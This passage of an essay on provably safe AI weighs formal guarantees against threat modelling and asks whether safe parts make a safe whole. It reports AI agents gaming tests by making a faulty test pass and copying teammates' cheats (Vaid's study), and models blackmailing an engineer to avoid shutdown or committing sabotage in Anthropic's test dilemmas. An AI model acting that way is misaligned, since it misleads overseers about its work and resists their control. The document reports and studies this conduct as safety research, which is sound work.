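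Omohundro is more optimistic about modelling in general, because he thinks the known laws of physics already account for everything in ordinary life. Even if he is right, the laws alone don't provide a model that anyone can calculate with. Another critic in the same exchange argued that someone who knew only the fundamental theory and had never seen water freeze could not predict how it freezes under pressure. Engineers fill such gaps with measurements. Omohundro agrees that engineers' models come partly from experiments, so the trusted base of a proof about a physical system includes test results.

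In reply, Ammann largely concedes the point about people. Ammann recommends guaranteed safe AI for areas with solid science and no chaotic behaviour, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but considers it less suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do, unless their differences average out over a large population. Ammann also doesn't consider it a promising way to build a safe chatbot. This considerably narrows what the approach can offer, since Dickson argues that all the most serious threats eventually involve an AI interacting with people.

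### Facts that must be measured and stay true

Even a perfect model needs data on the system's initial state, which can be hard to collect. Dickson's example is a Google project that took years to map about a millionth of a human brain, produced 1.4 petabytes of data and still needed people to correct the results by hand. Ammann replies that only precise predictions require complete data. This reply is convincing for systems like the guard on the reservoir, which needs only the current water level and can allow for an error in it.

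Keeping the assumed facts true is harder. In 2024 a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. Omohundro cited the disaster as one that better engineering could prevent. A sceptical reader asked how anyone would prove that a ship won't lose power. Modelling the ship at the level of basic physics isn't feasible, while a circuit diagram makes the proof trivial because power sources on circuit diagrams never fail. A useful model between these extremes covers only the failures its builders thought of. A proof about the design also doesn't stop a shipyard from cutting corners or a crew from ignoring the manual. Omohundro would extend the guarantees to records of manufacture and maintenance, which would help, but whatever produces those records then becomes part of the trusted base.

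Attackers, who were the original reason for wanting proofs, make this worse. Omohundro raises the problem in the discussion that follows Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*. Mechanical engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, but someone who tampers with the steel during manufacture can make those models false. Computer memory has a similar known weakness, called Rowhammer. Repeatedly reading certain memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring cells, so a correct program may run on altered data. Omohundro proposes modelling the deeper layer as well, down to the electromagnetic behaviour of the chip. That would close this gap but add new assumptions about the physics and about how closely each chip matches its design.

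In a related dispute about bridges, Omohundro argued that engineers already have precise design rules that work extremely well, and that a proof could show that a design produced by an AI follows them. A critic answered that the rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could search for a design that obeys every rule and still fails. Omohundro accepted that today's engineering practices would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and presented formalised rules as a first stage. Until someone writes better rules, a proof of compliance protects against carelessness much more than against sabotage.

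Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a given machine is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication, which can tie a certificate to a particular piece of software. For a physical device, buyers would still have to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

Ammann's other safeguard is to monitor whether the assumptions still hold, as the reservoir's engineers could by comparing each new level with the predicted one. The warning comes only after an assumption has failed. Monitoring therefore helps if an assumption drifts slowly or fails at a random moment, when the reservoir probably has room to spare, but it helps much less against an attacker who can wait until the reservoir is full.

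Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring but says it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That objection is fair against promises of certainty about the world, but less fair against a conditional guarantee, where the monitor checks whether the condition holds. Monitoring has also worked best in practice so far. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found monitoring to be the only approach with demonstrated use in production, though its guarantees cover only one or a few steps ahead.

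### Writing down "no serious harm"

In the same discussion after Goldhaber and Omohundro, Hatfield-Dodds set the exercise of writing a world model and a safety specification for a biology laboratory. They would have to block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for work on spreading engineered genes through wild populations. A list of forbidden materials would not be enough, because the same experiment may be reckless or valuable depending on its purpose, its containment and what other people do with the results. Hatfield-Dodds concludes that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around the technology.

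Misinformation is even harder to formalize. Dickson considers a specification that a chatbot must never produce it. A genuine photograph can badly mislead people when presented out of context, so truth is not the right test. The developer also can't know who will eventually see an answer, so they can't know whose beliefs the world model should include.

The difficulty remains even when everything involved is software. A programmer who replied to Omohundro, and who favours code that carries its own proofs, distinguished between proving specific properties of a program and proving that it is no threat to anything else. Developers can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, or that it resists a large class of attacks. But the program might still send a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an undiscovered bug in somebody's database server. A specification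 that ruled this out would have to describe the flaws of every system the program might reach, including undiscovered ones.

The main reply is to prove something narrower. Omohundro says that the DNA proposal never involved a program that decides which sequences are harmful. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the synthesiser would refuse anything without the board's digital signature. Engineers can specify that check precisely, and it would stop an AI from ordering a virus that the board had not approved. That would be a real gain, because people can buy synthesisers today with no controls on what they make, as Omohundro notes. But the board would have to judge which sequences are harmful, and the proof would not show that its judgements were right. Tegmark and Omohundro had described design software that would produce only what was provably safe for humans, so the guarantee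 in Omohundro's later account is weaker than a reader of the paper might expect.

Ammann similarly replies that a specification can name the states a system must avoid without describing everything people want. An even narrower one can require only that a simple backup controller could still return the system to safety. This works where engineers know what a safe state looks like, as they do for a reservoir.

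Ammann has since added the idea of limiting harm relative to what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. If a flood has a 3% chance when the AI does nothing and a 3.1% chance when it acts, only the extra 0.1 percentage points count against the AI. A developer then doesn't have to guarantee that there will be no floods. The comparison still requires a definition of harm and a model of two futures instead of one.

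### How much of the promise remains

The replies about exactness, simulation and starting data address the critics' objections directly. A cautious model can support a proof without being complete. The replies about chatbots, approved DNA lists and backup controllers mostly change what the proof is about.

Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss whether guarantees are feasible, but about near-future AI in general when they explain why guarantees matter. Hatfield-Dodds adds that these arguments often come from different people, and the examples of Tegmark and Ammann support this. In his 2023 talk, Tegmark promised to make harm impossible even for a superintelligent adversary. Ammann says that guaranteed safe AI is not a cure for all AI risk and argues for research on it as one part of a portfolio. Tegmark's emphasis has also changed.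 In a later talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposes having neural networks write formally verified code, starting with the messaging app Signal. That goal is much more definite, but it does little to specify how an AI should behave in a laboratory.

Dickson doubts that probabilistic guarantees can fulfil the larger promise. Dalrymple and colleagues count a limit on the chance of harm as a guarantee, but a synthesiser that makes a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is of little use. Dickson also suspects that a guarantee with 50% confidence would need nearly as much modelling as one close to 100%. This seems right for a question like whether an AGI will escape human control, where nobody knows how to begin the calculation, but it is wrong for the reservoir, where rainfall records could support a range of limits with different odds.

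Omohundro regards the larger ambition as unavoidable, and argues from Gödel's completeness theorem that any safety property a system has must have a formal proof. The theorem shows only that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation those axioms allow. If a reservoir stays below 100 because the local climate is mild, and the axioms don't mention the climate, then the reservoir is safe but its safety can't be proved from those axioms. Adding the right axiom would supply the proof, but the critics' complaint is that the right axioms are hard to find.

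### What the critics would do instead

Hatfield-Dodds would rather people did "threat modelling directly", which means asking what could go wrong, who or what might cause it, and why the existing protections would or wouldn't stop it. For the reservoir, the answers might include an exceptional storm, a stuck gauge and an operator who bypasses the guard. The engineers could then build a spillway, install a second gauge and lock the control room without having to prove a theorem.

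The protections are layered so that one catches what another misses. If three barriers fail independently, each once in a hundred emergencies, all three will fail together once in a million. Real barriers are rarely independent, since a single power cut might disable the pumps, the gauge and the alarm. The critics would therefore keep testing the layers before and after a system goes into use.

Both critics still see value in proof. Dickson expects it to keep improving the software in cars, spacecraft and power plants, and Hatfield-Dodds wants to extend current techniques with "whatever actually works in practice", including formal verification. Safety engineers already combine proof with other evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats a formal proof as one kind of evidence among several in the argument that a system is safe, and judges it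 partly by how well the verified model matches the real system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and expects proofs to secure many components without removing every risk.

Threat modelling has a specification problem too, because a list of threats can leave out the one that matters. It also relies on experts to judge how likely each threat is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes gathering these judgements as slow and costly. Few people know both AI and the field at risk, groups of experts disagree, and there is little real-world data to check their estimates against. Repeated testing also has limits, especially against an attacker who looks for the rare input that the testers missed.

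### Whether explicit assumptions are easier to get right

Both sides agree that every argument for safety rests on assumptions about the world. Ammann thinks writing these assumptions in a formal language makes them easier to correct, because anyone can inspect them and software can search them for contradictions and surprising consequences. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the effort of building the formal model would be better spent on the threats themselves.

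*Asking the Right Question* (2026) bases the case for explicitness on a division of labour. A proof may run to thousands of lines, but the statement it proves is often short, so people can read the statement and decide whether it is what they want while a machine checks the proof. This matters more as AI gets better at finding proofs. Ammann writes that as verification scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". In 2024, Dickson similarly predicted that AI would help with proofs long before it helped with models and specifications. Fast progress in automated proof therefore doesn't refute the critics, though it does give people more time to work on the specifications and assumptions that worry them.

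A short statement can still be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also needs to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Writing good statements takes skill even when the ideas are already exact. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites a project in which expert mathematicians took a month to state a single theorem in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, before anyone proved it.

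AI systems can now draft such statements. The studies in the *Toward Safe LLM Agents* survey found that translations from ordinary language into formal language usually follow the formal language's rules but often fail to capture the meaning. The survey warns that this creates false assurance, since a proof of the wrong statement looks as impressive as a proof of the right one. *Eliciting Specifications* (2026) compared specifications for 189 programming tasks that a language model wrote directly in Lean with ones it wrote after a dialogue that made unresolved choices explicit. The model's partner in the dialogue was a simulated developer with access to a reference answer. Making the choices explicit helped under some conditions and not others. The tasks were small programs with known answers, a much easier case than a laboratory or a power grid.

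Formal statements seem most useful for exposing a wrong assumption that someone has already written down. An engineer who tries to prove the reservoir safe with 6 units of rain finds the step that fails and learns that the gates are too small. But an assumption that nobody noticed produces no failed step, so the original proof succeeds even though the reservoir might overflow between hourly readings. Finding such gaps requires someone to look at the real reservoir and ask what could go wrong, as the critics recommend.

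Hatfield-Dodds has a bet with one of Dalrymple's co-authors that would test the question on a small scale. Goldhaber and Omohundro had proposed designing a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody could pick it. Readers immediately asked what counts as picking. One imagined an electronic key that could find the right shape by feel, and another imagined a robot arm that takes the real key from its owner's pocket. To make the proof easier, Omohundro suggested physically separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that holds the correct pattern, so that an attacker could not discover the pattern by probing the keyhole.

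Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 that no such lock would appear. To win, the other side needs a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026, and the lock must then survive expert attempts to pick it until the end of 2027. The co-author later put the chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. If the deadline passes without a lock, the result will show how little anyone wanted to build one, but leave open whether a proof could have covered every way of picking it.

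## Do safe parts make a safe whole?

Hatfield-Dodds concluded from the example of the biology laboratory that safety is a property of a whole system. If so, a developer who has proved that every part has some property still has to show that the whole system has it. A short induction was enough to show this for the averaging kit. Structural engineers take a similar step when they design a building from rated steel, and Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to follow the example of bridge-builders. The engineers' method works well, but it relies on facts about steel and buildings that may have no counterpart in software.

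### How engineers rate a steel bar

S355 is a common grade of structural steel. The number is its nominal yield strength in newtons per square millimetre, as SteelConstruction.info's *Structural steels* explains. Above this stress, the steel begins to stretch permanently. The figure applies to pieces up to 16 mm thick, and thicker pieces have a lower rating. *BS EN 1990* (2005), the British edition of the European rules for structural design, requires designers to take material strengths from standardised tests, and normally to use a value that only 5% of the material falls below.

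Designers choose loads in a similar way. For wind and snow, they normally use a value that the weather has a 2% chance of exceeding in any year. They then multiply the loads and divide the strengths by partial factors. *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, by Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues, describes these factors as a way of dealing with uncertainty. *Steel Buildings in Europe*, a design guide, recommends factors of 1.35 for permanent loads, such as the building's own weight, and 1.5 for variable loads, such as people or snow.

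Suppose that a bar 100 mm wide and 10 mm thick has to hold up a permanent load of 100 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of ten tonnes, and a variable load of 120 kN. The bar's cross-section is 1,000 mm², so it can carry

1,000 × 355 = 355,000 newtons, or 355 kN.

The factored load is

1.35 × 100 + 1.5 × 120 = 315 kN.

The bar passes with plenty of spare strength, since the unfactored loads total only 220 kN. In the UK, the divisor for the bar's strength is 1.0, so the full 355 kN counts. The divisor for bolts and welds is 1.25, according to ArcelorMittal's *Introduction to resistance tables*. A welded joint with a nominal strength of 355 kN counts for only 284 kN, less than the required 315 kN. The engineer would have to strengthen the joint even though the bar is strong enough.

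Engineers can trust this calculation partly because they know how loads combine. A bar with two weights hanging from it carries their combined weight. The theory also covers loads that rarely peak together. In one of the guide's examples, snow is the main load, and the designer counts only 60% of the wind load.

The engineer also needs only a limited list of loads. *BS EN 1990* requires the design to cover every condition that people can reasonably foresee during construction and use. It assumes that qualified people design the structure, builders use the specified materials, and owners maintain the building and use it as the designer expected. These assumptions are part of the trusted base for the bar.

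Engineers are slow to add new materials to their design rules. BSI's *Eurocode* (2026) belongs to the second generation of the European rules, which will fully replace the first in the UK on 30 March 2028. According to Vrouwenvelder and colleagues, its new materials include glass and fibre-reinforced polymers.

Finally, nobody is usually trying to bring the building down. Suppose that a bar has a 5% chance of being weaker than its rating, and the wind has a 2% chance of exceeding its design value this year. If these are independent, the chance of both this year is one in 1,000, and even then the factor of 1.5 on the wind may save the building. But an attacker who could pick out the weak bar and wait for the storm could make the two coincide. The rules do allow for explosions and human error. For example, a designer can choose a structure that survives the loss of any one member. This also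 gives some protection against sabotage, but much less if the attacker has studied the drawings and removes two members at once.

### Two collapses that strength ratings did not prevent

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened on 1 July 1940 and collapsed into the water on 7 November. The wind first made its 853-metre main span rise and fall, then twist back and forth until it broke. The bridge's designers had treated wind as a steady push, but as the deck twisted, the direction of the wind's push changed, which reinforced the twisting. Engineers now call this self-reinforcing motion flutter.

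A better strength rating for the steel would not have revealed the problem. The rating is the stress a part can bear, and the model used to predict the stress left out the effect that destroyed the bridge. The ordinary rules of *BS EN 1990* apply only to static loads and to movements that designers can represent as equivalent static loads. When a load makes a structure accelerate significantly, designers have to analyse the motion itself.

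The second failure was in a connection. On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways collapsed in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing more than 110 people. The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the approved plans, each steel rod ran from the roof through a fourth-floor beam to a second-floor beam, and each beam rested on its own nut. During construction, the steel fabricator replaced these rods with two sets, one that hung the fourth-floor beams from the roof and another that hung the second-floor beams from the fourth-floor beams.

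The seemingly minor change doubled the load on the fourth-floor connections. Suppose each walkway puts a weight W on a connection. With continuous rods, the fourth-floor connection carries only W, because the second-floor weight goes straight into the rod. With two sets of rods, the fourth-floor connection carries the second-floor weight as well, for a total of 2W.

The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) found that the original design was already too weak. Each connection had only about 60% of the strength that the city's building code required for the original arrangement. The change doubled the required strength, which left the connection with about 30% of what it needed. Investigators used a television crew's videotape to estimate that 63 people were on the two walkways. They calculated that the heaviest load on a fourth-floor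 connection was 31% of the strength that the code implied, and the original arrangement would have held that crowd.

The National Bureau of Standards concluded that neither the materials nor the workmanship played a significant role. The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect had all stamped the drawings that showed the change. A part's rating is useful only if somebody calculates the load on that part in the actual assembly, and recalculates it whenever the assembly changes.

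### Two correct programs and one bank account

Software parts can also overload a connection that nobody has checked. Suppose that a bank account holds 100, and that the specification is that the balance never falls below zero. A program checks that the account holds at least 60 and then withdraws 60. It is easy to prove this program correct, since subtracting 60 from a balance of 60 or more leaves at least zero. Now two copies run at the same time:

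| Step | First program | Second program | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks for 60 | | 100 |
| 2 | | Checks for 60 | 100 |
| 3 | Withdraws 60 | | 40 |
| 4 | | Withdraws 60 | −20 |

Both programs followed their instructions exactly. Each program's proof assumed that the balance would not fall between the check and the withdrawal, but the other program lowered it during that time.

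Testing could miss this fault. If the gap between the check and the withdrawal lasts a thousandth of a second, and each program runs once at a random moment in the same hour, the gaps overlap about once in 1.8 million tries. An attacker, however, would send both requests at the same moment.

The usual remedy is to make the check and the withdrawal a single operation that nothing can interrupt. The second program then finds only 40 in the account and rejects the withdrawal. If the balance is zero or more before an operation, it is still zero or more afterward, so any number of programs can use the account in any order. The induction works again, but the rated part is now the operation on the account instead of the program that calls it.

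### Contracts between parts

Developers can catch such problems earlier by writing down what each part needs from the others. An assume-guarantee contract pairs an assumption about a part's surroundings with a guarantee about the part's behavior that holds as long as the assumption does. Cliff Jones published an early method of this kind in 1983, for programs that interfere with one another.

The contract for the original withdrawal program might be:

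- Assumption: nothing else lowers the balance between the check and the withdrawal.
- Guarantee: the program never takes the balance below zero.

A deposit program guarantees that it only ever raises the balance, which satisfies the withdrawal program's assumption, so one withdrawal program can safely share an account with any number of deposit programs. A second withdrawal program doesn't satisfy the assumption, because its guarantee allows it to lower the balance at any moment. The developer can see this by comparing two short statements, without considering every order in which the programs might run. A contract for the Hyatt connection would have included the assumption that the load is at most W, and the change to the rods would clearly have violated it.

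Suppose two parts have assumptions A₁ and A₂ and guarantees G₁ and G₂. They seem to fit together when G₁ ensures A₂ and G₂ ensures A₁. But this reasoning may be circular, because each part's guarantee depends on its own assumption, which depends on the other part's guarantee.

For example, suppose two programs keep sending each other numbers, and each sends back whatever it last received. Each meets the contract "if every number it receives is 0, every number it sends is 0". Together, these contracts don't guarantee that both programs will always send 0. If both start with 7, they will exchange sevens forever without breaking either contract, because neither program receives only 0s.

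The argument becomes valid if the first number each program sends is 0 and each later number depends only on numbers the program has already received. Then both programs send 0 first, so both send 0 second, and so on. This is an induction over time, like the one for the reservoir. Circular assumptions are safe when the system starts in a good state and each guarantee lasts one step longer than the assumption it depends on.

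This repair doesn't work for promises that something will eventually happen. If two people each promise to sign a document once the other has signed, both can keep their promises without ever signing.

Real programs get stuck in the same way. Programmers often use a lock to make an operation uninterruptible, which gives one program sole use of an account for a while. Suppose one program moves money from account X to account Y, and another moves money from Y to X. The first locks X and waits for Y, while the second locks Y and waits for X. Either program would finish if it ran alone, but when they run together, the locks that protect the balances leave both programs waiting forever.

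AI agents working in a team could rely on each other in a similarly circular way. A coding agent might skip some tests because a reviewing agent will examine the code, while the reviewing agent approves the code because the coding agent normally runs the tests.

### Which properties carry over from parts to whole

Whether a guarantee survives assembly depends on the property and on how the parts interact:

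| Property | When the whole inherits it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The output stays in a range | When the last part guarantees the range for every input | The clip on the cat-scorer |
| The program finishes | When the parts run one after another, but not always when they wait for each other | The two transfers |
| A bad state never occurs | When the system starts in a good state and no part's steps can lead out of the good states | Withdrawals as single operations |
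| Failure is unlikely | When only a failing part can make the whole fail; the chances may then add up | Parts that fail 1% and 2% of the time give at most 3% |
| A secret stays hidden | Not in general | The coin below |

The 3% limit holds whether or not the failures are independent, but the 1% and 2% must be correct for the parts as they behave inside the assembled system.

Confidentiality is the classic example of a property that every part of a system can have but the whole can lack. Suppose a hospital's secret is a single digit, 1 if a patient has a certain illness and 0 if not. One program tosses a fair coin and publishes the digit on heads or the opposite digit on tails. Readers are equally likely to see a 0 or a 1 whether or not the patient is ill, so they learn nothing. A second program publishes how that coin landed, which on its own also reveals nothing about the patient. But anyone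 who reads both outputs can work out the diagnosis.

A filter that checks each output separately would find two harmless digits. Confidentiality is hard to enforce because it depends on what an outsider can infer by comparing possible runs of the system, and no single run contains a forbidden event. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that, under some natural definitions of confidentiality, connecting confidential systems can produce a system that is not confidential.

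A stricter rule still holds when programs are combined. Developers can mark both the diagnosis and the coin as secret, and forbid every program from publishing anything that depends on secret data. If no part's output depends on a secret, then the combined outputs don't either. But this rule also bans the first program, which was harmless by itself, and the publishing of properly encrypted data, because both outputs depend on secrets. Like a sound but incomplete checker, the rule rejects some safe and useful programs.

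### Harmless abilities that become harmful together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents and the tools they can use. The paper represents these as a set of abilities and rules by which some abilities together give access to another. Suppose one agent can read medical records but can't send anything outside the hospital, and a second can post on a public website but can't access records. Neither can publish a medical record alone, but they can do so together if the first passes a record to the second.

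Spera's proof needs only three abilities: *u*, *v* and a forbidden one, *f*. The single rule is that *u* and *v* together give *f*. An agent with only *u* or only *v* can't reach *f*, but a team with both can. Spera concludes that any design that relies only on checking individual components is incomplete.

That is correct but not surprising, and Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Spera also provides a fast method for checking the whole team, and the proof gives no reason to think that such checks are hard. The method starts with all the team members' abilities, adds every ability that the rules make available, and repeats until nothing new appears. If the forbidden ability is not on the final list, the team can't reach it. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the rulebook.

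Safe agents always make a safe team when every rule in the system has a single prerequisite, so that one ability is enough to unlock the next. Any ability the team can reach then traces back along a chain to one starting ability. Some member had that starting ability and could have followed the whole chain alone. So if no member can reach the forbidden ability alone, the team can't reach it either.

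The method in Spera's paper can quickly decide whether a given set of abilities is a minimal dangerous combination. A checker can run it once on the full set, and then once more with each ability removed in turn. Spera's claim that this problem is coNP-complete, which would mean that no known method is fast in every case, therefore appears to be mistaken. Listing all the minimal combinations can take a long time, because there may be so many. If a forbidden action has 20 requirements and either of two abilities can supply each one, there are more than a million minimal combinations.

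Writing the rules is the greater practical difficulty. The method finds only dangers that follow from the written rules, so it would have missed the danger to the Tacoma Narrows Bridge if the rules had left out flutter. An agent that writes and runs its own code, or that talks to people, can combine abilities in ways that no list covers.

Spera also looked for joint prerequisites, where a task needs several things at once, in 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks. They appeared in 42.6% of the sequences (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench). This suggests that the convenient case, in which every rule has one prerequisite, is often unrealistic. It doesn't show how often agents can combine their abilities to do harm, because most joint prerequisites are innocent. In Spera's example of a travel assistant, booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check.

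An automatic rule identified the joint prerequisites in ToolBench, and two people checked a tenth of the sequences. Spera planned to repeat the analysis on two more datasets with independent labels, but had no results from them when the paper was published. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the method, so there is a commercial interest in finding that such dependencies are common.

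### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

In Spera's model, the team can do more than its members, but each member stays the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether individual AI agents change their behavior when they can see one another's work. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one visible test had the wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid told agents not to alter the tests or write code that recognised particular test inputs. An agent that could not complete the task was supposed to stop and explain why. Honest agents either submitted a correct program despite the failed test or pointed out the fault. Cheating agents made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for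 that one input.

Some agents worked alone. Others could open a shared record of the code that teammates had submitted, usually with a label that said whether the system had accepted it. In all, Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agent sessions on six commercial models, and registered the design and predictions of each experiment beforehand. Most of the sessions used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Its results, from several of the experiments, included these:

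| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and almost always rejected | 34% |

Seeing a cheat seems to have taught agents how to pass a test that honest code could not pass, which may explain why many copied even rejected cheats. Agents also seem to have treated an "accepted" label as permission. When Vaid showed them the same cheat and changed only its label, they copied it far more often if it was labeled "accepted".

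Some agents cheated without an example to follow. In teams that started with an empty record, 33% cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With this sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

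Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

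The effect also depends on the model. One accepted cheat in the record raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Warnings helped most when they came before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. Handing over to a new agent also helped. Of agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had first seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had seen an empty record.

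Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results therefore don't show how often cheating starts and spreads in real companies.

These results do show why a developer can't assume that an agent's test results will hold in a team. The 7% rate was measured without one of the conditions an agent can meet there. Suppose that one member of a team of four has cheated and the system has accepted the work. If the other three each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, all three would cheat about once in 2,900 cases. At 94% each, they would all cheat about 83% of the time. A safety plan that relies on several agents not failing together could therefore underestimate that risk by a factor of more than 2,000.

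A proof that covered every input would not have this weakness, because it would also cover records containing a teammate's cheat. The clip on the cat-scorer, for example, works whatever input the scorer gets. Vaid's results are therefore evidence against carrying over measured ratings, but not against using parts with proved guarantees.

The AI reviewer, a separate part of the system, worked well in the experiments. It approved only 1 of the 172 cheats it read, so it would have kept almost all of them out of the finished software, even though many agents copied what they saw. But this is a measured rate for a learned part, not a guarantee, and more attempts give the reviewer more chances to make a mistake. Vaid recommends that systems mark work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, because that label helps cheats spread.

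### What a kit of AI parts would need

The comparison with steel is sound for a particular property if a kit of AI parts meets these conditions:

- Each part's guarantee covers everything the part can receive in the assembled system, including messages from other parts, or else the contract states what the part assumes.
- Somebody has proved how the guarantees combine for this property, as engineers can for weights on a bar.
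- The parts affect one another only through connections that the proof includes. A shared account, coin or record of past work counts as a connection.
- Where assumptions run in a circle, the system starts in a good state and each guarantee outlasts the assumption it depends on.
- If anyone might attack the system, the guarantees hold for the worst inputs as well as for typical ones.
- Whoever changes a part or a connection repeats the check.

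A team of payment agents could meet all of these for the earlier rule that caps each recipient's daily total by making every payment through one filter, which checks and updates the total in a single operation. The cap would then hold even if the agents shared tools, copied each other's bad habits or came under an attacker's control, as long as they could not bypass or alter the filter. Only the filter, a small ordinary program, needs a guarantee.

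The same agents can't yet meet the conditions for the rule that they never mislead a customer. Even if each agent wrote only true statements, no known rule for combining them would prevent a false impression. One agent might correctly report that a fund rose 12% last year, and another that it charges no entry fee. A customer who reads both could conclude that the fund is a safe place for their savings.

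## Can learned systems be built from parts with known properties?

The filter on the payment agents is an ordinary program, which someone can write to a specification and prove correct. The agents are trained neural networks, and nobody writes a network's weights to a specification. If we can't establish the properties of trained networks, a construction-first approach can only use them as unverified components surrounded by parts whose properties are known.

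### Why training does not produce a rated part

Training starts with arbitrary weights and gradually adjusts them so that the network scores better on a set of examples. The developer chooses the examples, the scoring rule and the general layout of the network, but not the function that training produces. Many different functions can fit the same examples equally well.

Suppose a system is trained to score pictures made of two pixels, with brightnesses *a* and *b*. In every training picture the two pixels are equally bright, and the correct score is that brightness. The formulas *a*, *b* and (*a* + *b*)/2 all fit these examples perfectly, but for a picture with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, they output 1, 0 and 0.5. Because the developer trained the system instead of writing its formula, they have to find out afterwards which one it uses.

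For a language model, the corresponding question is how far good behaviour extends beyond the situations in its training. Anthropic had found that models from several companies sometimes misbehaved seriously in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this out of older Claude models. They first trained the models on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well in similar dilemmas. The average rate of misconduct on tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the assistant in the transcripts also gave ethical reasons for its choice, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much of this data.

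Even the larger improvement was narrow, because training on dilemmas like the tests did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

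Other training carried over better. In one dataset, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gave advice, so the conversations looked quite unlike the tests. Three million tokens of this material worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did best on the broader audit. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements from this kind of training also survived later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

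In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But people already knew how to measure these failures.

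In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) judges that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some training clearly does carry over to new situations, but developers can only find out how far by measuring it. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why their best methods work, and they warn that a score of 0% on their tests doesn't guarantee safety in every situation. Steel ratings are also based on measurement, but engineers know why a bar that passed in the laboratory will behave the same way in a bridge.

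### Proving properties of a finished network

A developer can instead try to prove something about the weights that training produced. The usual method takes a range of inputs and computes, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron can produce. If the final range contains no bad output, the network is safe for every input in the starting range.

These ranges soon become too wide. Take a ReLU unit, which outputs max(0, *z*), where *z* can be anything from −1 to 1. Its output lies between 0 and 1. If a network subtracts this unit from an identical one with the same *z*, the result is always 0. But a method that tracks only the range of each unit has to allow for one being at 0 and the other at 1, so it gives a range of −1 to 1 for the result. Real networks contain many such dependencies between units, and the errors can grow with every layer.

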